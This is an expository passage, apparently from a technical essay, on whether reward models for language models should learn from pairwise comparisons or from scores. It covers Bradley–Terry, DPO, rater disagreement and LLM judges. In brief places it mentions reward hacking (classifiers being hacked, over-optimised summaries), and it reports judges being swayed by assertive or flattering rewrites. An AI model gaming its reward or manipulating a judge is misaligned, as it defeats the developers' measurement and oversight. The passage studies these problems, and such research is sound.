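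Comparing two texts removes a rater's bias only if the bias affects both texts equally. This takes care of differences in how generously raters score, since a generous rater would raise both scores. But if a rater gives an extra point to anything long, only the longer text gets it, and that point can decide the comparison. Tastes that raters share, such as a preference for length, can therefore still affect the results.

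The offset also cancels if one person scores both texts instead of choosing between them. If the strict rater gives them 3 and 5, the developer can subtract one score from the other, which removes the offset and keeps the size of the gap. Alternatively, the developer could subtract each rater's average score, 4 for the strict rater and 7 for the lenient one, so that both raters' scores become −1 and +1. This requires each rater to have scored many texts, with similar average quality across raters, and it can go wrong. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who chaired the programme of a machine learning conference in 2012 and found that adjusting scores for each reviewer was "significantly harmful".

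Wang and Shah have a more surprising objection. Many researchers believe that when raters' scales are arbitrary and unknown, only the order of each rater's scores is useful. Wang and Shah prove otherwise, using a case in which each of two raters scores one of two texts, assigned at random. Neither rater has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess, and is right half the time. Their method picks the higher-scored text with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores:

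$$P(\text{pick the higher-scored text})=\frac{1+w(\text{gap})}{2},\qquad\text{for example } w(\text{gap})=\frac{\text{gap}}{1+\text{gap}}$$

In the example of the strict and lenient raters, the misleading assignment gives a gap of 1, and the method still picks the good text 25% of the time. The other assignment gives a gap of 5, and the method picks the good text 92% of the time. The average is 58%, compared with 50% for always picking the text with the higher score. The method works because the difference in quality adds to the difference in leniency under one assignment and subtracts from it under the other, so the text with the higher score is more often the better one when the gap is large.

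This shows that uncalibrated scores have some value, but it is a weak argument against comparisons. The gain over guessing can be tiny, and either rater would have got this pair right every time by looking at both texts. Wang and Shah also have careful judging in mind, such as peer review. They exclude quick crowd work because people's scores there may contradict their own rankings.

### Is comparing easier?

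A simple argument suggests that scores should always be at least as useful as comparisons. A person's scores for two texts show which one they preferred, but the preference alone doesn't show the scores. Turning scores into a preference can't add information, by a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that the case for scoring has a hidden assumption that people compare two things by scoring each of them first. If they don't, a direct choice can be more accurate than one worked out from scores. In most of their experiments, direct choices were both more accurate and faster. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) adds that direct choices and choices worked out from scores differed more on more subjective tasks.

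This may not hold for long chatbot answers and needs to be tested there. A rater has to read two texts to make one choice, but could give two scores after the same reading. Some pairs are also hard to compare because their faults differ. If one answer is accurate but rude and the other is friendly but has a wrong date, the rater has to decide which fault is worse. Still, earlier researchers, including Christiano and colleagues in 2017, avoided numerical scores because they worried that scores would be noisy, poorly calibrated and mentally taxing to give.

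### Measuring quality by counting wins

The idea of building a scale from people's choices is almost a century old. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In Thurstone's model, an observer's reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The preference will often change when two specimens are similar in quality and rarely when they are far apart, so the share of comparisons each one wins measures the distance between them.

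The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, which the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described in 1929 as a way to rank chess players. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. For example, a player with a strength of 4 has an 80% chance of beating a player with a strength of 1. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application.

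For language models, the strength of a text y for a prompt x is exp(r(x, y)), where r is the reward. The chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability that a person prefers one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance, 1 into 73% and 3 into 95%. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats Thurstone's model and this one as cases of a single model that differ only in the curve that turns the difference into a probability. The most common version of Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution.

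Suppose people compare summary A with summary B 100 times, and B with C 100 times. To fit the model, we set the reward gap between the two summaries in each pair to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the first summary's win rate.

| Pair | Win rate | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| B over C | 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| A over C (predicted) | 90% | 9.33 to 1 | 2.23 |

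Nobody compared A with C, but the model can add the gaps to predict that A would win about 90% of the time. Thurstone's normal curve gives 91%, so the choice of curve hardly matters here. With 100 comparisons per pair, the 95% interval for the predicted win rate runs from about 83% to 95%.

The prediction also provides a way to test the model. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone looked back on this work and called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but stressed that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. If people compared A with C and chose A only 60 times in 100, no set of three rewards could match all the results. The best fit would predict win rates of 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each 13 points off the observed rate.

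### From win counts to a reward model

A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so a separate reward for each text would not help score new ones. Statisticians solved a version of this problem long ago. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an extension of the model in which each item's log strength is a weighted sum of its measured features. We can use the estimated weights to predict the strength of an item that nobody has compared. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that reads the prompt and the text.

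Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the text that the rater preferred and y_l for the other one. The loss, averaged over all the comparisons, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network gives the preferred text a reward 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal and 2.13 if the preferred text's reward is 2 points lower. When 80 raters in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.39 points higher, the same value as in the table. A larger gap would reduce the total loss on the 80 choices of A by less than it raised the total loss on the other 20.

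Human judgement need not follow the logistic curve, even though the curve is convenient. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent motivations for the model and argues that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest one for pairwise comparisons. This simplicity makes the model a good starting point but is only a weak reason to believe that it describes raters correctly.

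People compare pairs of texts, but the finished reward model scores texts one at a time, which saves a lot of computation. Song and colleagues note that a judge that can only compare answers may have to compare every pair to rank them. For 16 answers, that means 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but it leaves some pairs uncompared.

### How many comparisons are enough?

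A score out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice can take only two. It would be natural to expect scores to pull ahead as the data accumulate. Shah and colleagues showed in 2015 that they don't. With n judgements of d items, and noise of standard deviation σ in each judgement, the best achievable average squared error per item is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

when the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. The same expression holds for scores, with a different constant. (This σ is a number, unrelated to the logistic function.) Four times as many judgements halve the typical error in either case. The better method is therefore the one with less noise per judgement, after allowing for the constants, however large the budget. The theory can't say how much less noise a comparison needs, because its bounds on the constants for comparisons are far apart.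 The advice in Shah and colleagues' earlier paper is to collect a few judgements of both kinds on items with known answers and measure the noise.

These results assume that the model of how people choose is correct and that the rewards are not too far apart. If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so the fitted gap is infinite. Shah and colleagues need a limit on the size of the rewards because very high win rates are hard to tell apart. A win rate of 99% means a gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% means a gap of 6.9, but either could easily produce 100 wins in 100 comparisons.

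Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that datasets for language models typically contain only one comparison of any two texts. The preferred text in each pair therefore has a win rate of 100%. The network can learn useful differences in reward only because it has to fit thousands of pairs at once. If raters preferred the politer of two similar answers in 70% of pairs, the network can learn a moderate reward for politeness even though no pair was compared twice. How well this works depends on what the network treats as similar, which the formulas above do not cover.

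Even a reward that predicts choices well on ordinary pairs can still be hacked, as the Sudoku classifiers were.

### Is either text acceptable?

The gaps between A, B and C are the same whether their rewards are 2.23, 0.85 and 0 or −2.77, −4.15 and −5, so all three texts could be excellent or all three could be useless. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero. This is convenient, but a reward of zero doesn't mean a text is good enough to publish.

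The rewards of two texts are comparable only if a chain of comparisons links the texts. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so they never compare a poem about a goldfish with a recipe for soup, and the rewards for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. The network still outputs a number for both texts, but the comparisons do not show that the one with the higher number is better. The difference may come from how the network happened to generalise.

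The constant that comparisons leave undetermined doesn't change the optimal policy, but it matters when a program has to decide whether to show any answer. A company might want its chatbot to admit that it can't help when the best of 16 answers is still bad, but a threshold on a reward fitted only to comparisons can't reliably identify those cases. Raters could supply the missing information by also marking whether the better answer is acceptable, or by comparing answers with a standard refusal.

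### How much better is the better text?

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a preference only from raters' inconsistency. Raters might choose A over B 80 times in 100 if the gap is moderate, and 95 times if it is large. If raters were perfectly consistent, every win rate would be 0% or 100%, and the comparisons would give only a ranking. Estimating the strength of a preference therefore requires assuming that raters are inconsistent in a particular way.

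Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that unequal gaps in quality can produce equal preference rates. In its example, the gap between specimens B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, but the observer's reactions also vary more for the better specimens. As a result, the observer prefers B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Someone who assumed that reactions varied equally for all specimens would conclude that the two gaps were equal.

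Whitfill and Slocum give a starker example. One pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters will nearly always choose the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

This matters when training has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and a second model does slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 units overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only such choices can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The theorem assumes that each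 choice is free of error, so it leaves out the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model uses to infer how strong a preference is. They argue against that inference using the two examples and the shortage of repeated comparisons, and their argument is convincing for the extreme cases.

They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If the amount is w, the reward model minimises the squared error

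$$\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-w\big)^2$$

Five raters gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each label took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. One label was 6.34, for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and another was 0.13, for a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Because the first model was trained for that task, the result mainly shows that the amounts are not just noise. The raters did not actually pay these amounts, and people may overstate what they would pay.

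This proposal is a compromise between comparing and scoring. Raters still see both texts, so any offset cancels, but they also name an amount for how much they prefer one. Some raters name larger amounts in general, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation.

Lambert describes scales on which raters mark how much better one answer is than the other, including an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. In practice, he says, almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward, which discards the size of the preference.

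### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single reward, but raters may disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

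The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then gains 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so a reward model fitted to them scores the answer without it 1.39 higher. A reward model fitted to honest scores on a common scale would learn the average and favour the answer that mentions the grant.

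Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the Bradley–Terry model handles comparisons from raters who disagree. If developers compare all pairs equally often and have unlimited data, the learned reward ranks texts by their Borda count, which is a text's average chance of beating another text. Borda count is a voting rule that can overrule a majority. For example, if 60% of raters rank three texts A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A.

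| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward because raters always prefer it to C. The fitted model predicts that raters would prefer A to B only 42% of the time. If C had not been in the dataset, A would have received the highest reward. The reward for a text therefore depends partly on which other texts people compared it with.

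Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which text has the highest average value. They also prove that the learned ranking is correct if disagreement is spread the same way around every text's average and its distribution is not too unusual. The ranking can be wrong when some texts divide people much more than others.

Asking for scores doesn't easily solve this problem. Averaging the scores in the Pell Grant example makes sense only if one user's 10 points are worth as much as ten other users' single points, which is doubtful because each rater uses a personal scale. Averages also give more weight to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Raters can also gain by exaggerating their scores, just as they can gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for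 example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

Hidden context can also come from the developers. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model fitted to the whole set isn't given the criterion each rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model fitted only to the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model fitted only to the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for one fitted to both.

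The researchers then trained a model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each text, with a wider range where the raters' choices conflict. The training data didn't need to record which question each rater had answered. Judging each text by the bottom of its range instead of the average reduced one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

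A single reward can't represent some disagreements between raters. If a third of raters rank three texts A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can match these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three texts the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Lambert adds that one person's preferences can also be circular when the choice is complex, and that they change over time and depend on how the question is framed.

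One alternative to finding a best text is to look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Rafailov and colleagues mention older research that takes this approach. In the circular example, this policy picks each text a third of the time. Scoring texts one at a time can't produce a circle, but averaging the scores would hide a real conflict between the raters.

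### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The derivation starts from the optimal policy for expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the total Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

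$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to that prompt. In the difference between their rewards, it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

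The summaries in the first section provide a check. At β = 1, the optimal policy raised the probability of the accurate summary from 35% to 49.5% and lowered that of the vague one from 60% to 31.2%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.35 and −0.65. They differ by 1, the same as the gap between the two proxy rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Putting it into the logistic loss, with the policy π that is being trained in place of the optimal one, gives

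$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This formula is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities of two existing texts under two models, so the program doesn't have to generate text during training. Each step makes the preferred text more probable and the other less probable. Pairs that the policy has in the wrong order get more weight. If the difference inside σ is 2, the weight is 0.12 when the difference is in the right direction and 0.88 when it is in the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

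Direct preference optimization still involves a reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward the Bradley–Terry model could learn can be written as β times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model, up to a constant for each prompt. The language model therefore acts as the reward model and relies on the same assumptions about noise and disagreement.

The cancellation needs only a difference between two texts for the same prompt, so subtracting two scores from one rater would work as well as a comparison. Whitfill and Slocum replace the logistic loss with a squared error and train the policy directly on the amounts that raters would pay.

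The loss also does not constrain the overall probability of the two texts. If training halves the probability of both, the difference between their log-ratios stays the same, and so does the loss. The probability removed from them goes to other texts, which may be ones nobody has compared.

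## Do comparisons give a better signal than formulas and scores?

A reward fitted to comparisons might beat a formula only because it uses human judgements, in which case a reward fitted to human scores might work just as well. Testing whether comparisons are better than scores requires an experiment that changes only the format of the judgements. The evidence against formulas is strong, but the evidence on comparisons versus scores is mixed, and some of the clearest results come from language model judges rather than people.

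### Learning to summarise from people's choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts, which often include a short summary by the poster. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who read only the summary.

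The researchers hired and trained labellers, paid them by the hour and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing a post, each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The labeller then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeller preferred, not on how confident they were. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

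Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries from one model, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. Using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. When the researchers discussed a pair, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from missed details rather than differences in taste, although discussion can also persuade people to give way.

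"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and trained language models against it with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on the reward, reached about 65% after an adjustment for length. Because training had made the summaries longer, the adjustment lowered the figure by about 5 points.

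The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same amount on high-quality summaries for the other models to imitate. Their result shows that training on comparisons produced a large improvement, but training on better examples might have produced one too.

### ROUGE against the learned rewards

Stiennon and colleagues tested the formula more directly in a separate experiment. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the same imitation-trained model and varied only the rule for picking the best one, using either ROUGE or one of three reward models. Labellers then judged the chosen summaries.

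With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it appeared to decline much faster as n grew. This was true even compared with an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data.

Part of the problem is that a copy of the reference summary gets the highest possible ROUGE score, but could only tie with the reference in a comparison. Labellers already preferred the trained models' summaries to the references, so matching the references more closely was no longer an improvement.

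Human-written references can also be flawed. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Paulus and colleagues had used, labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. Omissions were common because news sites often wrote these summaries for readers who had already seen the headline. A summary that reproduces these faults gets a higher overlap score.

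ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs, about as often as labellers agreed with each other.

The reward model could also detect differences that word counts miss. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

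The learned reward model did the same job much better than ROUGE, but it still had faults. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Strong optimisation against an earlier version of the reward eventually produced summaries that labellers liked less.

### Do people judge better when they compare?

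Stiennon and colleagues did not test comparisons against scores, and they justify their choice of comparisons by citing other research. They mention that Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward to people's ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a model trained on that reward to those from a model trained on ROUGE. Scores from people can therefore beat ROUGE too, so beating ROUGE is evidence for using human judgement but not for using comparisons in particular.

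The experiments by Shah and colleagues do favour comparing, though it is uncertain how far this extends to judging long pieces of writing.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers both scored summaries and compared them, which allows a rough check of whether the two formats agree. On a 1-to-7 scale of overall quality, they gave a 7 to 45% of summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback, 23% of the posters' own and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size. The comparisons produced the same order, with the feedback-trained models above the posters' summaries and the imitation-trained ones below. Labellers can evidently detect a large average difference between systems with either format.

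Fitting a reward is harder because it depends on judgements about individual texts, which are often similar. Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, when both summaries were varied samples from the same trained model. Even these uncertain choices seem useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices helped the reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving them out made it less accurate.

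Comparisons also don't record the reasons for a choice. In one post, a woman worries about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and about whether her bridesmaids will get anything done. One summary covers both worries but wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

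The labels do not show how much each labeller valued accuracy. Separate scores for coverage and accuracy would have kept that information. The researchers had written a scale for such scores, which defines each quality and limits accuracy to 5 out of 7 if a summary includes anything that is not in the post. With these scores, a developer could decide how to weigh the two qualities and change the weights later without collecting new labels.

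The researchers also switched from comparisons to scores when they tested their models on news. Their models' summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news articles, with little overlap in length. Direct comparisons would have mixed up the quality of the writing with the labellers' preferences about length.

### Fitting the gap between two scores

Collecting scores does not oblige a developer to fit a reward model to each score separately. If several answers to the same prompt have scores, the reward model can learn the differences between them instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when this helps. For two answers with scores s₁ and s₂, the alternatives are to minimise

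$$\big(r(x,y_1)-s_1\big)^2+\big(r(x,y_2)-s_2\big)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[s_1-s_2\big]\Big)^2$$

The difference between two answers' scores helps when something about their shared prompt raises or lowers all its scores. For instance, each worked example might add one point to an answer's score, while answers to hard prompts score lower overall and tend to contain more examples.

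| Prompt | Worked examples in the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 7 |
| Easy | 1 | 8 |
| Hard | 2 | 4 |
| Hard | 3 | 5 |

A simple reward model whose only input is the number of examples would fit a straight line to these scores. The best line subtracts one point per example, so training on this reward would remove examples from the language model's answers. A reward model fitted to the two differences would correctly add one point per example, because the difficulty of the prompt cancels in the subtraction.

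Lee and colleagues write the expected score as f(x, y) + b(x), where b is the effect of the prompt alone. The reward model can represent f but may be unable to represent b. When the developer picks the reward from a finite list of candidates, their guarantee for fitting scores includes a term for the part of b that the reward model can't represent, and more data does not remove it. Their guarantee for fitting differences has no such term. They also construct a case in which fitting scores keeps leading to worse answers, while fitting differences almost always leads to the best ones once there are enough prompts.

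This protection covers only errors that all the answers to a prompt share, so differences between raters remain if different people score the answers.

Subtracting can also throw away useful information. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is an unknown weight multiplied by a feature, and the feature is 1 for most answers and 2 for a few. If 1% of answers have the value 2, every score gives information about the weight. But two answers to the same prompt have different values in only about 2% of pairs, and in the rest the feature cancels, so they give no information. An estimate of the weight from comparisons can therefore vary much more from one dataset to another than an estimate from scores.

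For linear reward models, which add up weighted features, neither fitting scores nor fitting differences is always better. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which answers to the same prompt sometimes differed in the relevant feature. With no prompt effect, fitting scores did better in every one of these runs. When the answers rarely differed in that feature, fitting scores did better until the prompt effect became large enough, after which fitting differences did better.

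They then tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model to 1,000 varied prompts, scored by three existing reward models. Each method fitted a linear scorer on 800 of the prompts and used it to choose answers to the other 200. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly better choices for all three reward models. With 512 answers, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available answer by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Human raters seldom score 64 answers to one prompt, so the result is most relevant to scores that a program or another model can supply in bulk.

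Lee and colleagues report that earlier experiments also disagree. Guan and colleagues found that training on pairs led to better mathematical reasoning than fitting numerical values directly. But when Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games in 2017, neither fitting preferences nor fitting numerical returns gave consistently better play. Returns are totals from the game, so they don't have the inconsistent scales that make human scores hard to use, and comparisons had less inconsistency to correct than they would with several raters.

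The theory covers differences between numerical scores, which show how large each gap is. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off arises when the data record only which option was chosen and the developer uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Machine judges are easier to distract with pairs

Many developers now use language models as judges in place of people, and there is direct evidence against using comparisons with these judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench collection. After each judge picked the answer it preferred, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The table shows how often the judges then reversed their preference, averaged over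 the four models.

| Change to the losing answer | Reversed when comparing | Reversed when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A low rate of reversals does not prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a judgment. Tripathi and colleagues therefore built a second test with a known right answer. Each of its 400 prompts came with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them.

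When the tone was left unchanged, the two larger judges could usually identify the better answer by either comparing or scoring, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. After the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, mostly where that answer broke only one or two instructions, but stayed about the same for scores. The scores therefore still reflected how well answers followed instructions, which addresses the concern that a judge might rate everything alike.

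The judges also rarely declared a tie in comparisons. When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the four models gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing them, the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed it.

The experiments have limits. OpenAI models wrote the altered answers, and the four judges came from only two families, Llama and Qwen. The test with known right answers covered only formatting instructions, where a careful judge can check each requirement separately. A scale may work less well for a poem, where the requirements are harder to list.

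### How a choice magnifies a small difference

Suppose a judge would rate two equally good answers 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but a confident tone raises one to 5.3. If the judge has to give whole numbers, both get a 5, but if it has to choose between them, it picks the confident one, and the label doesn't show that the gap was only a tenth of a point.

A trivial bias can distort a reward model more when the judge is very consistent than when the judge is erratic. If the judge's impression of each answer varies randomly between readings with a standard deviation of 0.05, the confident answer wins 92% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts that into a reward gap of 2.46, larger than the gap for a summary that wins 80% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, the confident answer wins only 53% of comparisons and the gap is 0.11.

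Rounding probably doesn't fully explain the results of Tripathi and colleagues, because they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Seeing two answers together may also make tone more noticeable, since tone is the main difference when the content is the same.

Comparing two answers magnifies small differences, which can be useful. If the answers differ only in that one has the correct date, they may get the same overall score, but a careful judge who compares them will choose the correct one. Comparison magnifies small differences whether or not they matter, so its value depends on which ones the judge notices.

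This makes the results of *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) hard to interpret. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models, acting as judges, to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and to score every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict. The two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner even when the answers don't differ meaningfully in quality.

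That is possible, but nobody had established which answers were better. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale had little room to separate them. The instability was also concentrated in certain pairs. For half of the pairs, no more than 4% of one judge's verdicts and 6% of the other's were in the minority. The judges may have detected small but real differences in those pairs or had a consistent bias, and the data can't show which.

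Repeated scores for the same answer also varied, typically by about 0.6 points, so a single 8 and a single 9 are weak evidence that two answers differ. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 comparisons matched the verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time. Repeating scores or comparisons reduces random error, but it would not remove a consistent preference for assertive answers.

Neither study measured people, so the large difference between 35% and 9% is not an estimate for human raters. Earlier research cited by Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive writing also influences people, and that the preferences people state directly can conflict with those their ratings imply. This conflict shows that comparisons and ratings are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. People might be easier to distract when comparing answers, as the machine judges were, or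 they might notice an error in one answer by reading the other.

### Which format suits which judgements?

Comparisons are most useful when raters use the scale differently and each has judged too few texts to correct for those differences. They are also a good choice when most answers are strong enough to get nearly the same score, provided the judges have the expertise to notice the differences that matter. When a hard prompt lowers the scores of all its answers, comparing those answers with each other removes that effect without anyone having to measure it.

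Scores are better when the criteria are explicit and a judge can check each one separately. They are also the safer default, on present evidence, when a machine judges whether an answer follows instructions. They make more sense when the two answers in many pairs are equally good, when answers differ greatly in length, or when the developer wants to keep accuracy separate from style. A program that must determine whether an answer is acceptable also needs some judgement on an absolute scale.

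A developer can often combine scores and comparisons by having one rater score two answers together and fitting the reward to the difference between the scores. This removes the effects of the prompt and of the rater's general strictness. But tone can still distract the rater, because they see both answers at once.

A finished judge can also use a different format from the labels it was trained on. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used only comparisons as labels to train a language model that writes criteria for an answer and scores that answer on its own. For each labelled pair, the model scores both answers several times. Training then reinforces each score for the preferred answer that is above the rejected answer's average, and each score for the rejected answer that is below the preferred answer's average.

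They compared this judge with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. The ordinary reward model was right more often on RewardBench, a standard test, at 86.3% against 84.3%. The judge was right more often on RM-Bench, which includes versions of answers in different styles, at 78.7% against 70.3%. Its written criteria and reasoning may account for much of the difference, because the ordinary reward model outputs only a number. But both learned from the same labels, so a reward fitted to comparisons need not be as easily misled by style as one fitted in the most common way.

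## Can a model still hack a signal built from comparisons?

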